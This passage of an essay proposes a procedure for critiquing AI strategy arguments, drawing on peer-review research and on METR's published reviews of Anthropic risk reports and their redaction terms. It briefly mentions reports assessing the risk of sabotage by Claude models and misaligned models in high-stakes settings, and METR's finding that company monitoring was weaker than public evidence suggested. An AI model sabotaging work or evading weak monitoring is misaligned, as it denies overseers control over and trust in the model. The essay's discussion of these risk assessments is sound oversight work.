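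The simulation can't show how often a rebuttal corrected a real mistake, because Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that reviewers learned nothing from rebuttals. If many real rebuttals did correct mistakes, ICLR's final list could be better than its first-round list. Some of the agreement that the replay failed to reproduce may have come from reviewers responding to the same good evidence. The model defines "quality" as whatever independent reviewers of a paper would agree on, so the model can't detect a mistake that they all share.

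An experiment at NeurIPS in 2021 gives a little more evidence. Two separate committees reviewed the same 882 papers, each with its own rebuttals and discussion. If this process had moved both committees towards the truth, their scores should have become more alike. But the correlation between their average scores barely changed, from 0.575 before to 0.586 after. However, some authors put more work into answering the committee they thought more likely to accept their paper, which could have hidden an improvement.

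### When evidence changes a reviewer's mind

Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025), in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, are more favourable to rebuttals. They used a language model to label the tactics in authors' replies to reviews of a sample of 4,000 papers, and compared these with changes in ratings. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with higher ratings, while vague or evasive defences tended to leave ratings unchanged.

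Evidence-backed clarification was fairly weakly linked to a rise in the rating, with a coefficient of 0.23 in their regression. The coefficient was 0.55 for the other reviewers' average rating and −1.01 for the reviewer's own first rating, since a low rating has more room to rise. Replies that agreed or disagreed without giving reasons also went with higher ratings (0.19). A bare "we disagree" seems unlikely to persuade anyone, so this result may partly reflect papers that were already heading for acceptance. People who write good papers may also have better evidence to offer. Kargaran and colleagues say that their results are correlations.

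They also noticed that many changes, mostly increases, came within an hour of the reviews' release. Few authors could have written a careful reply by then, but reviewers could already see each other's ratings.

Reviewers might also change their minds too little because they cling to their first impression, which psychologists call anchoring. *AgentReview* (2024), a simulation in which language models played the reviewers, offers this as one reason that removing the rebuttal changed few decisions. The randomised trial in *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* is better evidence because it used people. The experimenters asked 108 computer science researchers to review a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated figure. One group saw only a frozen frame, in which the method hardly improved on the baseline. After this group had submitted its scores, the experimenters told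 them that a technical fault had frozen the figure, showed them the full animation and let them revise their scores.

Seeing a frozen figure instead of an animation lowered the reviewers' first scores. After the correction, their scores were indistinguishable from those of people who had seen the animation all along. So reviewers can apparently change their minds when a correction is clear, though the experiment made this easy, because the new evidence was unambiguous and nobody was at fault.

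Few replies to criticism of an AI strategy argument will be clear-cut. Amodei could show that a critic had misquoted a number, and the critic would probably accept the correction. But no such correction could settle whether evaluators can learn enough in 90 days. A critic who changes position on a question like that may have heard a good argument or may just be tired of being the only one who objects.

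This matters most for outsiders, because on a panel made up mainly of insiders, the critic who doubts a shared premise will often be alone. At ICLR, a reviewer who alone gave a low score was the one most likely to change their score. But a commissioned panel doesn't have to agree, because it isn't filling a fixed number of conference places. The commissioner can remove much of the pressure to agree by never asking for a joint verdict.

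### Letting authors revise without losing the first review

Authors should be free to improve an argument in response to criticism, since that is much of the point of a review. But if readers see only the repaired version and a favorable review of it, they can't tell how much the critic had to correct. If the critic found serious faults in two premises, readers have reason to distrust the others, even after the author repairs those two.

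METR has dealt with this problem by publishing more than one review. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and published both reviews, each with an appendix on how they differed. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of another Anthropic report's section on automated research. It recommended the original to readers because that was its judgement of the report as first received.

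Two reviews take extra work and may confuse readers. A table listing each change and the objection that prompted it would help. The author should also mark changes that no critic asked for, since an unexplained change to a premise may introduce a flaw that nobody has reviewed.

### What a power to redact can hide

AI companies hold evidence that outsiders need, and in return for access they usually want some control over what a critic publishes. Two pieces of work METR published within three weeks of each other show how differently this can turn out.

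The first was a review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of how Anthropic's August risk report dealt with misaligned models in high-stakes settings. They say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that it was fairly light and drew only on the company's internal version of the report. The second, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

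| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | The internal report and a large amount of other private data |
| What Anthropic could remove | Anything, including the whole review | Any information that was not public |
| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In the October review, METR saw examples in the internal report that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, though it still agreed that the risk was probably low. Anthropic let METR publish this, and Anthropic's comments led to minor changes in wording and method but did not change any conclusion.

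A company with a veto does not always use it to suppress criticism, but one company's decision not to block a review is little reassurance about vetoes in general, because readers never see the reviews that companies do block. Suppose critics write ten reviews, four of them unfavourable, and companies block two of those four. Readers would see six favourable reviews out of eight, or 75%, when only 60% of the reviews written were favourable.

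METR's terms have since changed. Akinai (2026), a Japanese news report, says that six METR staff began working with nearly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, but it could still make redactions. It redacted the November assessment heavily, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that might help other AI developers move faster.

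METR could publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had made redactions and disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These terms allowed METR to disagree with Anthropic. In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

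The redactions directly affect Amodei's case for a waiting period, because the best evidence for his first premise is METR's finding on research speed, which seems to come from the November assessment. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but a second critic who might have read it differently never got to see it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains why this is a particular problem for AI. The study of how people might lose control of AI has no settled methods, and companies rarely make standard claims that someone could verify. Cotra concludes that nobody can develop safety standards on the basis of opaque judgement. By contrast, an auditor can check a company's accounts in private because accounting has settled rules (the comparison is not Cotra's). The more a conclusion depends on judgement, the more it matters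 that other people can see the evidence.

Demanding full publication could leave critics with no access. A commissioner could instead let a second critic, from a different school of thought, see the redacted material under the same terms. The second critic would only have to report whether they would draw the same conclusion.

The review should state its terms, whatever they are. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where the text notes it. Any critic with private access could include a similar statement, and an author's refusal to allow it would be useful information for the commissioner.

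Most AI strategy arguments rely mainly on public premises, so their authors need much less control. They should be able to request the removal of trade secrets, personal information and details that would help someone cause harm. The editor should decide each request and always reject requests to remove a conclusion.

### How a community absorbs objections

An author can let a criticism be published in full and still use the reply to keep it from changing anything. In *Notes on Effective Altruism* (2022), the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen described one way this happens. A critic argues that effective altruists are trying to do good in the wrong way. A defender replies that if the critic knows a better way, effective altruism recommends that one. Nielsen called this "EA judo", because the defender uses the force of the objection to strengthen the position under attack.

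The critic was probably objecting to what particular donors and organisations do. The defender may be sincere, and even right about the principle, but the reply doesn't commit any of those donors or organisations to acting differently.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, took up the wider question that year in *Criticism of Criticism of Criticism*. In his experience, psychiatrists readily accept general attacks on their profession but react badly to a specific claim about a particular treatment or colleague. He thought effective altruists were similar. A community can therefore seem open to criticism because it welcomes the kind that requires nobody to do anything. By his account, the specific objections that annoy people are usually more useful.

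That is good advice for most critics, but a commissioner who insisted on it could exclude the objections that outsiders are best placed to make. "This whole field assumes that intelligence brings power" is a general criticism that may be correct. The critic should try to tie it to a decision. Soares's complaint about multiplying probabilities was also general, but he backed it with two different totals from his own answers, which Carlsmith could respond to.

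Amodei could easily defend his proposal by treating objections as support for it. For example, he could answer Gould and Bostock's four-month estimate by saying that it shows why an agency needs the power to lengthen the wait. This would be a fair answer, since his proposal includes that power. But he could give the same answer to any estimate, however small, so readers couldn't tell what result would count against the plan. Authors should therefore say, for each objection they accept, which sentence of the argument they will change or, if they won't change any, what finding would have made them do so.

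### A recommended order

The exchange should begin with the critics' independent reviews and probabilities, which the editor keeps in a copy that nobody can alter. ICLR's website overwrites old ratings, and researchers can study the changes only because outsiders saved the first versions (Yang, Wei and Pei, 2025, *Paper Copilot*). This step can fail if critics soften a first review because they know readers will eventually see it. They may be franker if the editor promises to publish any correction next to the passage it affects, so that early mistakes don't keep hurting their reputations.

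Next, the author gets a week to point out misreadings and factual errors, citing the passage that proves each one. This step fails if the author also sorts the objections. The critic corrects what is wrong but keeps any objection that still holds after the correction. If the author and critic can't agree on what a passage means, the published review should give both readings.

The author then writes one reply to the whole panel. It should cover every major objection in the editor's order of importance and say whether the author accepts it, rejects it or can't yet tell. A single reply takes less work and makes unanswered objections easy to see. Carlsmith's published replies show how useful this can be, because readers can find the points he conceded. But an author may answer the easy objections at length and hurry past the rest, as the *AI 2027* forecasters did in their same-day reply. A deadline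 of three or four weeks would be better than a same-day reply, but a longer one encourages the author to rewrite the whole argument.

After that, each critic answers in a page or two, without consulting the others. They say which objections they withdraw, what changed their mind and how probable they think the conclusion is. A critic can reasonably withdraw an objection because the author showed them a source they had missed, but not because nobody else seemed worried. New objections go in a separate list, so that nobody can accuse the author of ignoring them.

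Critics may not respond to the authors' reply. At ICLR 2025, by Kargaran and colleagues' count, reviewers joined the discussion for only about half of the reviews. The commissioner should hold back perhaps a fifth of the fee until the critic responds. Some critics will defend their first review out of pride, and others will give way out of politeness. Comparing the critic's two texts and two probabilities will reveal large changes, but the commissioner can judge whether a change was justified only from the critic's stated reason, and people don't always know their own reasons.

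Last, someone who wrote none of these texts reads them all and lists what remains unresolved. This takes about a day. Each entry should record who believes what, what evidence might settle the matter and how much the recommendation depends on the answer. An entry on the waiting period might read: "The author and the model evaluator think 90 days is enough to find serious faults in a new model. The aviation engineer thinks it takes a year. Nobody has checked past evaluations. If the engineer is right, the law needs a much longer wait."

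A third party who shares the author's premises may treat an objection as answered because the answer sounds familiar. One who wants to seem fair may list trivial and fatal complaints as though they were equally serious. Both sides should see the list before publication and be able to add entries but not remove them. If the author and a critic both say the same important point is missing, the commissioner should ask someone else to write the list.
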